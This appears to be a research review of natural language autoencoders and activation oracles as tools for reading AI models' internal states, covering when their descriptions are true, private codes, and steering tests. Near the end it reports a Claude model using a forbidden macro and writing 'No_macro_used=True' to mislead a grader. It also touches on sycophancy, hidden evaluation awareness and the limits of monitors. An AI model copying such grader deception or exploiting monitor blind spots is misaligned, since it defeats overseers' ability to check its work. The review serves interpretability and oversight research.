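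Reinforcement learning also reduced the ordinary Qwen NLA's share of true claims, from 21 per cent after the warm start to 7.6 per cent by the end. For the NLA with false summaries, the share rose from 0.08 to 0.7 per cent, so training corrected very little of what Claude had deliberately got wrong. Denamganaï, who reviews these results, takes them as evidence that reconstruction doesn't select against false claims.

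There are two likely explanations for why a mostly false description can score so well. One is that the reconstruction depends mostly on a few true words. Even when Claude was writing falsehoods, it nearly always correctly quoted the last fragment of the passage, which is exactly where the activation comes from. When the researchers trained another NLA using only the last paragraph of each summary, it still reached an FVE of 0.67. The other explanation is that the false claims vary with the text in a regular way. If an NLA always described passages about dogs as passages about baking, the reconstructor could learn that "baking" goes with activations for dogs and reconstruct them well from a false description.

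The experiment was limited to one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic had used for the same model, and the researchers published it as a forum post. Denamganaï notes that the experiment doesn't address whether a language model is a valid judge of these claims. A biased judge could change the percentages considerably, but bias alone seems less likely to explain a tenfold difference, since the same judge assessed both NLAs and one of them had learned from false statements.

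### Changing one claim at a time

An overall score can't show which claims in a description contribute to it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) therefore replaces only one claim with a false alternative and measures that claim's grounding, which is how much worse the reconstruction becomes.

The calculation starts with the cosine similarity between the original activation and the rebuilt one. Some similarity would exist by chance, so Dingeto measures the average similarity between mismatched pairs and rescales the result:

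score = (cosine − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

Suppose the cosine is 0.92 and the chance level is 0.50. The score is (0.92 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.84. Someone then changes "forest" to "desert" in the description, and the cosine falls to 0.91. The new score is 0.82, so the claim about the forest has a grounding of 0.02.

A claim counts as grounded if its grounding is above a threshold. Dingeto applied the test to a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and checked 1,517 specific claims that a language model had picked out as salient. The descriptions had an average score of 0.84, but only 4.2 per cent of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1 per cent at 0.05 and 1.6 per cent at 0.10. The claim about the forest would fall just short of the lowest threshold.

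The true share of grounded claims is probably higher than 2 per cent, because the reconstruction is not very sensitive to changes of this size. In a control that used a topic the activation was known to encode, the method recovered the topic only 28 per cent of the time. If the main test missed grounded claims at the same rate, 2.1 per cent would become about 7.5 per cent, but this correction is rough because the control worked differently. Repetition could also hide some grounding, because if a description mentions the forest twice and someone changes only one mention, the reconstructor can still use the other.

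The result also depends on careful editing. Dingeto compared two language models as editors and found that one made valid edits only 68.4 per cent of the time. That model tended to rewrite the surrounding text, which made claims look about seven times more grounded than they were. The audit used the other model, whose edits were valid 99.3 per cent of the time.

If specific claims contribute so little, something else must explain the score of 0.84. Dingeto altered whole descriptions to find out what mattered:

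| Change to the description | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Hide words such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Hide the words that carry content | 0.04 |

The score mostly holds when a report is reworded, but not when its content words are removed. This suggests that the score depends more on the general subject, which many different words can convey, than on particular facts. A linear probe also recovered the general subject from single activations about three times as accurately as specific facts. Many of the facts may therefore be missing from the activation, or present in a form that a simple probe can't read. The verbalizer's wording is equally confident in either case.

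These results fit Šekrst and Geld's argument that reconstruction rewards a claim for its effect on the rebuilt activation, whether or not the claim is true. The results come from one small model, and language models chose and edited the claims in most of the work. The paper is also a preprint.

### False words that carry information

A grounded claim can be false, because the reconstruction may depend on a word that the verbalizer and reconstructor have come to use with a meaning other than its ordinary one. Dingeto calls this a private code.

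To detect one, researchers need to know exactly what is true, so Dingeto trained small models on stories that a program generated from a template. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. The activation comes from a point before the juggling, so it can't contain the last two facts. The NLA's description of it scored 0.94, and the table lists the claims in that description.

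| Claimed | True | Score lost when changed | Result at a threshold of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The character is Mia | Mia | 0.01 | true, not grounded |
| She is at a market | a forest | 0.10 | false, grounded |
| She carries a mirror | a compass | 0.11 | false, grounded |
| She goes on to paint | juggle | 0.14 | false, grounded |
| She finds a shell | a bead | 0.00 | false, not grounded |

The claim about painting affected the score most, although the story had not yet mentioned any activity. The word "paint" must have given the reconstructor some other information about the activation. The only true claim, Mia's name, had almost no effect on the score.

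Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. To confirm that they were private, Dingeto used a second reconstructor that had never trained on this verbalizer's descriptions. In the affected parts of the template, between 53 and 89 per cent of the claims were grounded with the original reconstructor, compared with between 8 and 23 per cent with the new one. True claims that had been grounded mostly remained so. If the second reconstructor had just been worse overall, grounding should have fallen for the true claims as well.

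Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already looked for hidden codes in the Claude NLAs. They paraphrased the descriptions, changed the order of the points, or translated them into French, and FVE dropped only slightly each time. This drop didn't grow during training. FVE fell much further when they shortened a description to two or three sentences or rewrote it to remove contradictions. They attribute the larger drop to the information these changes remove.

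In a similar test on a released Qwen NLA, Denamganaï had an outside model reword the descriptions without changing their meaning. A typical rewrite moved the rebuilt activation by 2.1 per cent of the distance to the rebuilt activation for a different conversation. About 5 per cent of rewrites moved it by more than a quarter of that distance, and nobody could have predicted which ones from reading them.

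These tests provide evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or the order of the points, but much weaker evidence against codes made of false claims. A good paraphrase or French translation of "Mia is at a market" keeps the same claim, so the score may hardly change if the reconstructor has learned to treat markets as forests. Ruling this out requires checking the report against known facts or using an independent reconstructor.

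The clearest evidence so far for private codes comes from eight-layer models and stories with a few dozen possible words. It shows that ordinary NLA training can produce such codes, but not that the NLAs for Claude contain any. Dingeto attributes the released Qwen NLA's high score to the general subject of the text rather than to private codes.

### A true description against a false rival

Denamganaï asked whether the reconstructor could rank a true description above a false one. It always ranked an NLA's description above those of other conversations, but it ranked the description above a copy with one altered claim only 60.2 per cent of the time. With a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that isn't clearly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

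The angles between activations show why the second comparison is hard. The reconstructor's output was already about 22 degrees away from the true activation. On average, a single false claim increased this error by 0.06 degrees. Lightly rewording the description while keeping every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much. Using a description of another conversation increased it by 23.86 degrees. Light rewording therefore lowers a score based on these angles far more than a false claim does.

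Scores may still weakly favour true descriptions. Denamganaï had expected fluent falsehoods to be harder to reject than mechanical word swaps, because they read more naturally, but they were easier to reject. The original descriptions beat the fluent falsehoods 60.2 per cent of the time, and beat six kinds of single-word swap between 48 and 51 per cent of the time. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so confirming the difference would require a larger experiment.

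The test assumes that the NLA's original description is true, but given the error rates above, some of its claims were probably false before anyone changed them. If a conversation was about patents, "trademark" and "copyright" could both be wrong, and there would be no reason for either to score higher. Comparisons like this would pull the result towards 50 per cent even for a reconstructor that was good at recognising true claims. A better test would first check each original claim against the conversation and use only the true ones.

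In other respects the test favours the NLA. The reconstructor was trained with the verbalizer and would have learned any conventions they share, and the test compares its output with the real activation, which a human reader never sees. Denamganaï also discarded edits that hadn't changed the meaning. A language model acting as judge confirmed a change in only 48 per cent of the edits meant to alter one claim. The paper is a draft about a single NLA, and it supports only the modest conclusion that nobody has shown that this NLA's score reliably distinguishes true details from false ones.

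### What would make the score track truth

Standard training never presents the reconstructor with a false description and requires it to give a lower score. Denamganaï proposes adding such a requirement. One common way to write it is

loss = max(0, γ − s(true) + s(false))

Here s is the score of each description for the same activation, and γ is the margin by which the true description's score should exceed the false one's. With a margin of 0.05 and scores of 0.92 for the true description and 0.91 for the false one, the loss is 0.04. It reaches zero once the false description scores 0.87 or less. Training on many such pairs would push the reconstructor to respond to a single wrong word. Denamganaï hasn't yet tried this, and it requires pairs in which somebody knows which description is true. Researchers can easily produce such pairs for claims about the input, but not for claims about what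 a model intends.

Dingeto tried two ways of rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims, using the released NLA. The reward rose both times, but a separate audit found no more grounding than before. The verbalizer had changed how it divided information into sentences, which affected what the reward counted. Even a reward that did increase grounding might encourage private codes, because a false word used as code still counts as grounded. Any new training objective would therefore need a test that is not used in training.

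Researchers have outlined better tests. Denamganaï suggests deleting claims from a report to check whether its score tracks truth. If it does, deleting a false claim should raise the score, but deleting a true one should not. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* separates two qualities that a reconstruction score combines. To measure how informative a description is, the researchers compare an independent model's predictions from that description with predictions from a description of something else. They count unsupported and contradicted claims separately, so a description's overall usefulness can't offset its false details.

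Another approach is to test for facts that a text reveals only indirectly. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays by native speakers of nine different languages. The researchers know each writer's native language, so they can check whether NLA descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations reveal it. They also ask Qwen3-8B directly, in 32 wordings, to see whether it can identify the language from the essay. A verbalizer can't get a perfect score on such a test just by naming the essay's subject.

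The most thorough remedy so far changes the target model instead of the NLA. Dingeto's method, RECAP, adds small linear predictors to the target during its training. Each one must read a chosen fact from an internal state, and the model's training minimises

total loss = language-modelling loss + w × prediction loss

The weight w controls how much the predictors matter. The model learns to encode the chosen facts so that a simple probe can read them, which gives a new NLA definite information to report. On the template stories, reports from new NLAs stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. The model's ordinary predictions barely changed.

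The method worked less well on Pythia-160M, a small model trained on real text. When the chosen facts were the words that had appeared shortly before, about 44 per cent of the words in the NLA's descriptions were correct with RECAP, compared with 6 per cent without it. Independent probes did much better, ranking a word that was present above one that wasn't at least 95 per cent of the time. Much of the remaining error therefore arose when the verbalizer turned the activation into text.

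Most of RECAP's gain disappeared within 250 steps when Dingeto continued training Pythia without the predictors, although using them at every tenth step preserved much of it. Developers also have to choose the facts in advance and supply the right answers during training. They can do this for words in a text, but they have no comparable set of right answers for whether a model is planning to deceive someone.

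## Whether the text comes from the activation or from its writer

A claim in a report can be true without having come from the activation. In the rigged calculator example, the verbalizer could have done the arithmetic itself, and it can also fill in general knowledge. If an activation contained little more than the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas", the verbalizer could still write that the model was thinking of Austin, even if the target model had never worked out that answer.

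Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information privileged if people can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. An activation h depends on the text x that the model has processed and on the model's weights θ:

h = f(x; θ)

Anyone who has the text already knows x, so the activation can add only what depends on θ, such as information stored in this particular model or how it processed the text. Denamganaï similarly argues that when a transcript settles a question, an overseer can't do better by monitoring activations than by reading the transcript.

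This suggests two controls. Researchers can give the same questions to a reader that has only the text, and check whether the verbalizer does any better. Or they can ask about facts that are absent from the text and that the verbalizer could get only from the activation.

### Readers that see only the text

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues applied the first control to two methods. One, a model trained on LatentQA questions, received activations from every position in the prompt. The other, Patchscopes, inserts a single activation into an ordinary language model without training it for the task. They took the questions from a dataset that earlier researchers had used to show that such methods work. For example, the prompt might mention the United States, and the verbalizer had to name the country's currency.

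Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, was both the target and the verbalizer. Another copy received the prompt and the question but no activations. Across six categories of question, the LatentQA model and the text-only copy both averaged 64 per cent accuracy, while Patchscopes averaged 38 per cent. With Ministral 8B, another open model, the text-only copy was the most accurate at 68 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for LatentQA and 27 per cent for Patchscopes.

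The researchers then trained another model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct prompts from activations, and gave its imperfect reconstructions to an ordinary copy of Llama. When the reconstructions used activations from every position, this copy also averaged 64 per cent. The verbalizer may not recover the prompt and then answer from general knowledge, but the test can't rule this out.

An NLA can also get much of its reconstruction score from the prompt's wording. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* describes an NLA whose verbalizer received activations from 12 consecutive positions and had to describe the last activation. Its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA. This NLA reached an FVE of about 0.8, but a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description,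 reached 0.64. The copying didn't seem to be a major problem on the researchers' other tests.

### The same words with different states behind them

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "text inversion" for answers that rewrite the text near an activation. Activation oracles are trained heavily on this kind of task, since about 600,000 of their roughly one million training examples ask for nearby words. If the text mentions modular arithmetic and an oracle answers that the model is uncertain about it, the oracle may have recovered only the topic and guessed the uncertainty.

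*Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a longer account of the same work, describes a test in which rewriting the text can't help. The target, Qwen 3 32B, received mathematics problems in two versions. One version might give the length and width of a swimming pool, and the other only its floor area, leaving out dimensions the model needed. The researchers looked for neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that could occur in the reasoning for both versions. They gave the oracle activations from these phrases alone and asked it whether information was missing.

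For 53 of the 54 phrases, the oracle gave the same answer for the complete problem as for the incomplete one, and it never identified what was missing. It also reported missing information for 59 per cent of the complete problems. The model may not have represented the gap at those words, in which case even a perfect reader would have failed, but this can't explain the oracle's false alarms.

Two other tests went badly as well:

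- Arithmetic. The oracle had to predict the answer before the model wrote it. It kept answering "10" and "12", whether the correct answer was 138 or −8369.
- Sycophancy. A hint about the user's preference made the model switch its answer, and its reasoning never mentioned the hint. The researchers measured how often the oracle ranked a response influenced by the hint above one that wasn't. It did so 60 per cent of the time when it had activations from the whole response, against 50 per cent for guessing. With only ten responses of each kind, this is weak evidence that it detected anything.

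The oracle did somewhat better at explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10 per cent of its answers were specific and correct. Removing the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text left about 5 per cent, or roughly 100 of 2,300 turning points. The researchers then edited the earlier reasoning in 15 cases so that the model would change course for a different reason, but kept the words at the turning point the same. In one case, the model had used an algebraic identity to check that 17 × 23 = 391, and the edited version checked the last digit instead. The oracle's answer changed correctly, but "units digit" appeared just before the turning point. All the other answers that changed correctly also repeated a nearby keyword.

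An oracle can also answer from its own knowledge. Qwen models know about subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the 1989 protests in Tiananmen Square, but they often give false answers about them or refuse to discuss them. An oracle made from Qwen has the same knowledge. Jakkli and colleagues asked one about censored subjects with and without activations from the target, and it revealed the information more readily without the activations. They think the oracle's training had partly undone the censorship. An auditor who saw only the answers could easily have concluded that the oracle was extracting secrets from the target's activations.

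In the clearest success, the researchers steered the target by adding a small amount of a "pirate" direction to its activations, too little to visibly change its text. A language model that read the text did not detect the change, but the oracle did. However, acting like a pirate is the sort of hidden instruction that oracles are trained to recognize, so the result may not extend to less familiar changes.

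### Invented people

For the second control, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues invented people with favourite foods, sports and board games, and trained the target on their biographies. In the strictest version, both the names and the answers were made up. A verbalizer that hadn't trained on the biographies could answer only by getting the facts from the target's activations. Both methods scored zero on every question.

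The researchers next varied which of the two models had learned the facts. For the LatentQA method, the average scores over six kinds of question were:

| Which model had learned the invented facts | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Only the target | 0% |
| Both | 24% |
| Only the verbalizer | 27% |

If the verbalizer was reporting what the target knew, the score in the last row should have been zero. It was about as high as when the target had learned the facts too. The lower two rows come from a version with at most ten possible answers to each kind of question, so guessing from the right list would have been correct at least a tenth of the time. The verbalizer's knowledge of the people is still needed to explain a good part of the scores.

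The zero in the first row is harder to interpret. The researchers confirmed that the target had learned the facts, but a model can learn a fact without representing it at the layer and position examined. They averaged results over layers 1 to 15, in the first half of the model. In the version where both models had learned the facts, a simple probe trained directly on the target's activations was right only about 25 per cent of the time, so the activations may have contained little information about the facts for the verbalizer to report. These experiments also used 8-billion-parameter models and methods older than the NLA.

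### Secret words

Experiments with secret words give much stronger evidence that some text comes from the activation. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues used the four NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released for open models. They fine-tuned three versions of each target model, each to hint at a different secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. They then ran the original NLA on the new versions without training it further.

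The descriptions included the secret word at 14 to 27 per cent of token positions. Some of this could have come from hints in the model's replies, so the researchers repeated the count using only the user's message and its surrounding formatting, which were identical for all three versions and contained none of the words. The descriptions for this part included the right word at 12 to 25 per cent of positions and another version's word at no more than 2.8 per cent.

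Neither source of guessing can explain this difference, because only the activations changed. The text and the verbalizer were the same each time, and the verbalizer had been trained on the original model, so it had no information about a new version's hidden word. In the hidden-objective audit, by contrast, the NLA started as a copy of a target that already contained information about the hidden objective.

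An auditor would still face a practical problem. Most descriptions didn't mention the secret word, and an auditor who doesn't already know it would see "moon" among many other nouns. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, try to remove the irrelevant words by subtracting the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's:

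Δ = h(x; θ_new) − h(x; θ_original)

Because the text x is the same in both terms, much of what the two models represent about it should cancel, leaving mainly what the fine-tuning changed. The verbalizer then describes Δ, although it was trained only on ordinary activations. The researchers tested 20 secret words for each of the four models and recovered most of them. The most useful positions came before the user's prompt, where the text is the same in every conversation and the model hasn't written anything yet. Further reinforcement learning on differences improved recovery, including for secret words not used in that training.

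The method was less successful at detecting emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad examples in one narrow area, such as risky financial advice, starts to misbehave in other areas too. It did better than a baseline that saw only the models' outputs, but worse than the best existing methods for comparing models.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues used word analogies to check whether a verbalizer can describe such a combination at all. In the standard example, they would add the activations for "king" and "woman", subtract the one for "man", and see whether the description included "queen". When they took the activations at the words themselves, the descriptions included the expected word 80 to 87 per cent of the time and almost never included the subtracted one. The expected word wasn't in any of the three inputs, so the verbalizer couldn't have copied it.

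The writer might have recovered "king" and "woman" and completed the analogy itself. But descriptions that mentioned neither of the added words named the expected word even more often, in 91 to 95 per cent of cases. The results were weaker at later positions in the prompt, especially for the smaller models.

### Models trained to explain themselves

If the activation supplies part of the text, a verbalizer that resembles the target might read the activation better. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested what they call the privileged access hypothesis, that models trained to explain their own internal states do so more accurately than other models trained to explain those states.

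The target was Llama 3.1 8B, and the explainers were copies of it and other models. In the main task, each explainer received a direction from the target's activations and learned to produce an existing label for it, such as "city names". The researchers tested the explainers in two ways. For features they had left out of training, a language model scored how closely each new description matched the existing label. For whole activations, which have no labels, a second model used the description to predict where in a text the corresponding pattern would be active. Both scores are out of 100.

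| Explainer | Match with labels for new features | Prediction from descriptions of whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, an earlier version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained further to follow instructions | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after alignment of its activations with the target's | 74.1 | 33.8 |
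| No explainer: the label of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Llama 3.1 70B is the most capable model in the table, but it did worst of the trained explainers until the researchers gave it a better way to translate the target's activations into its own. Self-explanation also did better than explanation by other models at predicting how the target's output would change after someone altered an activation or removed part of the input.

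In the table, two close relatives of the target explained it about as well as it explained itself, which doesn't support the special view of itself that "privileged access" suggests a model has. Similar models represent concepts in similar directions, so a relative only has to learn to put those directions into words, while an unrelated model first has to learn what they mean. Aligning the 70B model's activations removed most of its disadvantage on new features, but less on whole activations. The labels used in training came from an automated method, so explanations that matched them perfectly would repeat any mistakes in them.

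A verbalizer's greater capability can sometimes outweigh the benefit of similarity to the model it reads. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a verbalizer built from a 27-billion-parameter model that used a small adapter to read features from a 1-billion-parameter model. It did better than the smaller model's own verbalizer on all three test sets, but it had no such advantage when the target model had 4 billion parameters. *Explaining SAE features with foreign natural language* reports that another model's verbalizer reliably described what a feature meant, with the help of a linear map between the two models' activations.

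Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues had little success using one model to read another's activations. When Ministral read Llama's activations with the LatentQA method, it answered 0 to 20 per cent of questions correctly, depending on the category, while Llama answered 41 to 84 per cent correctly from the same activations.

A reconstructor might be able to use descriptions that its own verbalizer didn't write, or the pair might rely on a private code. Denamganaï found that rewording by an outside model usually did little damage. But the outside model's changes did more damage than substitutions suggested by the verbalizer itself when both changed the same amount of wording. The difference was 7.3 per cent of the distance to the rebuilt activation for another conversation, with a standard error of 3.4. This suggests that the reconstruction depends slightly on who chose the words. The outside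 model and the verbalizer were both Qwen models, so an unrelated writer might do worse.

### What a close relative brings with it

A copy of the target also has the target's habits of speech. Developers train chat models to describe themselves in particular ways, such as assistants that want to help. A verbalizer made from such a model could use these phrases even when the activation contains nothing of the kind. The verbalizer also keeps the style of Claude's warm-start summaries. A phrase like "the assistant wants to be helpful" could therefore come from the activation, the verbalizer's original training or the warm start.

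Training can also stop a closely related model from naming something it has detected. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words. In experiments described in *When activation oracles learn not to read*, a post on the same research, oracles built from a fine-tuned model failed to name the concept involved in the fine-tuning, but an oracle built from the original model could still name it.

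A simple probe found the concept in the fine-tuned oracles' own middle layers, so the information had reached them. They failed later, when turning it into a word, and disabling some of the middle and later layers restored the right answer. The oracles that failed were usually confident. An auditor might choose an oracle made from the exact model under investigation because it seems the closest match, and so miss what the training had changed.

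### An experiment that could separate the sources

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues suggest using questions that the target and the verbalizer would answer differently. If the verbalizer's answer changes when it receives the target's activations, that is evidence that it is reading them. The secret-word experiments come close to this design, but their verbalizer had no competing secret word.

A fuller version would train several copies of a model on different secrets and build a verbalizer from each. Researchers would then run every verbalizer on every target, always with the same prompt. Suppose the target's secret is "moon" and the verbalizer's is "ship":

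| The description mentions | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| "moon" | the activation |
| "ship" | the verbalizer's own weights |
| neither, only the subject of the prompt | the text |

Repeating this with the secrets exchanged would show how much each source contributes. The contribution of the activation is

P(description names "moon" | target's secret is "moon") − P(description names "moon" | target's secret is "ship")

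with the same verbalizer and text in both terms. In the comparison by Torrielli and colleagues, this difference was at least 9 percentage points, from 12 per cent for the right word and at most 2.8 for a wrong one. Changing the verbalizer while keeping the target fixed would give the corresponding figure for the writer. A probe should first confirm that each secret is present in the activations, so that a failure can't be blamed on the absence of anything to read. Researchers should also run each verbalizer without an activation, as Jakkli and colleagues did.

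A secret word is much simpler to report than the reasons and plans that auditors mostly want to know about. The same design could test reports of reasons if two targets gave the same answer to the same prompt for different reasons. For example, researchers could train one copy to recommend a hotel because it is cheap and another to recommend it because of who owns it. They would need to confirm by experiment that price drives the first recommendation and ownership the second. A verbalizer that then gave the right reason for each copy couldn't have got it from the prompt, the answer or its own training.

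## Whether claims about what a state does can be tested

Researchers can test a claim about what an internal state does, because the claim predicts what will happen if they alter the state, and that prediction can be wrong. For example, to test whether price drives a model's hotel recommendation, they can alter the state that represents the price and see whether the model recommends a different hotel.

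### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku used Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin. They first suppressed one group of features at a time, setting each feature to a negative multiple of its usual value. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and led the model to name other state capitals, but the features for naming a capital stayed about as active as before. When the researchers instead suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

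The researchers then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones on the original Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

If the model had only memorised that "Austin" completes this sentence, the swap should have made no difference. The researchers had also labelled and grouped the features before measuring any effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels to suit the results. When they inserted places that aren't American states, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly to change the answer.

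The experiment supports the claim that the model reached "Austin" by way of Texas. But Lindsey and colleagues also found direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used a memorised association alongside the two-step reasoning.

### The substitute model behind the graph

A model has far too many internal parts for researchers to try interventions at random. Lindsey and colleagues chose theirs with an attribution graph, which maps how features influence one another and the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to build one:

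1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's multi-layer perceptrons. Each of its features reads the model's internal state at one layer and contributes to the output of that layer and later ones. Only a small number are active at any token, which makes them easier to label. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.
2. For the prompt they want to study, they build a substitute model from the transcoder and the original attention components. They copy the original attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, and add a correction wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original. The substitute then gives exactly the same output on that prompt.
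3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one.
4. They remove the features and connections that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves about a tenth of the features and reduces the behaviour explained by only 20 per cent.

The calculation in step 3 is a multiplication:

contribution = a × w

Here a is the activity of the earlier feature and w is the strength of its connection to the later one. If a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 2 and a connection strength of 0.6 to a "Texas" feature, it contributes 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The total input to the "Texas" feature is the sum of all the contributions to it.

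The exact match in step 2 is little evidence that the substitute is good, because the corrections make up any difference. Without them, the best substitute for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original half the time, on a test that left out the easiest tokens. Even a perfect match without corrections wouldn't show that the two models worked the same way. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed features and measured the effects on other features. The graph's estimates of these effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measurements, where 1 would mean that both ranked the effects in the same order. Predictions were much less accurate many layers after the intervention.

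*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* identifies a more systematic fault, using a small network whose steps the researchers knew. If the network computes B from A and then C from B, the transcoder can represent this as two separate steps, from A to B and from A to C. The output is still right, but B no longer appears to contribute to C. Training can favour this version because it rewards using few features. The evidence that the same thing happens in real language models is preliminary. In the Dallas example, this fault would hide the Texas step, not invent it, so it is a bigger problem when a graph is used to show that a model skipped a step than when it is used to show that the model took one.

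Copying the attention patterns leaves another gap. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph linked the model's answer, "B", to the option with that letter, but didn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. In another example, the model refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling and capitals. At the scrambled words, the graph consisted almost entirely of corrections, which nobody can interpret.

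These faults matter less for the "Sacramento" result, because that answer came from the original model. Šekrst and Geld point out that a misleading substitute would tend to predict effects that don't appear in the original, although the features the researchers manipulated still belong to the substitute. They consider the Dallas experiment the best available standard, subject to that limit.

Interventions can also give inconsistent results. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for the final 6 in 36 + 59, the model answered 98, as if both last digits were 9. Suppressing the feature for the 9 should likewise have produced an answer ending in 2, as 6 + 6 does, but the model answered 91. The researchers also typically try an intervention at several layers and use the layer with the largest effect, which makes success more likely.

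### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

An NLA makes interventions easier to design, because researchers can edit its description in ordinary words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with the couplet about the carrot.

Lindsey and colleagues had already studied the same couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. The researchers then inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at this point in 25 poems, and the next line ended with the matching word in 70 per cent of cases. The model often rewrote the whole line to lead up to that word, as in "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". In the carrot couplet, the intervention worked only at the line break. Both findings suggest that the model was planning the line, since an intervention that just made one word more likely would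 not have to depend on its position or change the words before it.

For Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the NLA's description of the activation at the line break. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor R converted both the original description z and the edited description z′ into activations, and the researchers took the difference:

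Δ = R(z′) − R(z)

They then added this difference to the model's real activation h at the line break:

h → h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the steering strength. If h has length 50 and α is 0.5, the added vector has length 25. Using the difference between two reconstructions also cancels any error they share.

Once α reached 0.5, the model no longer ended the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. In one version, the man's hunger was "like a ferocious mouse". The researchers estimated the success rate at roughly half. Some of the other completions were odd, including one with a note saying it was meant to be humorous.

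They also replaced the model's activation entirely with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku when they used an NLA for the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. The NLA for Opus 4.6 may therefore not read the layer that matters most for the rhyme.

The steering result shows that the state at the line break can influence the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the original state was a plan, because the edited description contained the word "mouse" and the steering may just have made the model more likely to write that word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognised this problem, and another of their experiments avoids it.

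### Changing a reward to a penalty

That experiment followed an incident in the audit of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model used a macro despite instructions not to, and included the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. NLA descriptions presented the line as a trick to mislead the grader, though the model's own text contained no such reasoning.

To study awareness of a grader in a simpler case, the researchers used the prompt in which the user asks for an odd number but even numbers are rewarded. When Opus 4.6 gave an even number, it never mentioned the reward, but the reward appeared in the NLA descriptions.

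The researchers edited these descriptions so that even numbers earned a penalty, and they used the difference to steer the model at a single token, the closing bracket of the line that defined the reward. To reduce the effect of chance differences in wording, they averaged the results of editing five descriptions of that token. They repeated the procedure ten times with new descriptions.

The share of odd answers rose more than when the researchers added a random vector, which they did to check whether any disturbance of the activation would have the same effect. The model also answered with a number every time, so the steering hadn't just made it incoherent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captures a belief about the situation that comes before the choice of a number.

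The edit contains nothing about choosing an odd number, so this is better evidence than the rhyme. But Šekrst and Geld interpret the result more modestly: the added vector carries the content of the edit, and the model responds as it would if a penalty were stated in the prompt. The state clearly affects the choice, but it could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards a certain kind of answer.

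The random vector also can't rule out that the steering only erased the information about the reward, because a random vector is unlikely to erase that information. Without the system prompt, Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number, as the user had asked, so erasing the information would also raise the share of odd answers, even if the model never represented a penalty. A better test would start without a reward in the prompt and add the vector for "even is rewarded". Erasing information couldn't produce even answers there, because there would be no reward information to erase. The test would also need a more stable setting, because the model's preference for even numbers was fragile.

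### Three tests of evaluation awareness

The claim that a model believes it is being tested raises the same problem. Nobody can observe such a belief directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should strengthen or weaken it and checked whether more or fewer NLA descriptions referred to an evaluation.

The researchers first compared ordinary use with seven alignment tests and nine capability tests, applying their any-of-50 rule to each transcript. In ten of the 16 tests, more than 5 per cent of transcripts counted as aware. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a suspicion in its own text. Rates were low for ordinary conversations. The researchers also included conversations that Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as attempts to get round its safeguards, since these resemble alignment tests more closely.

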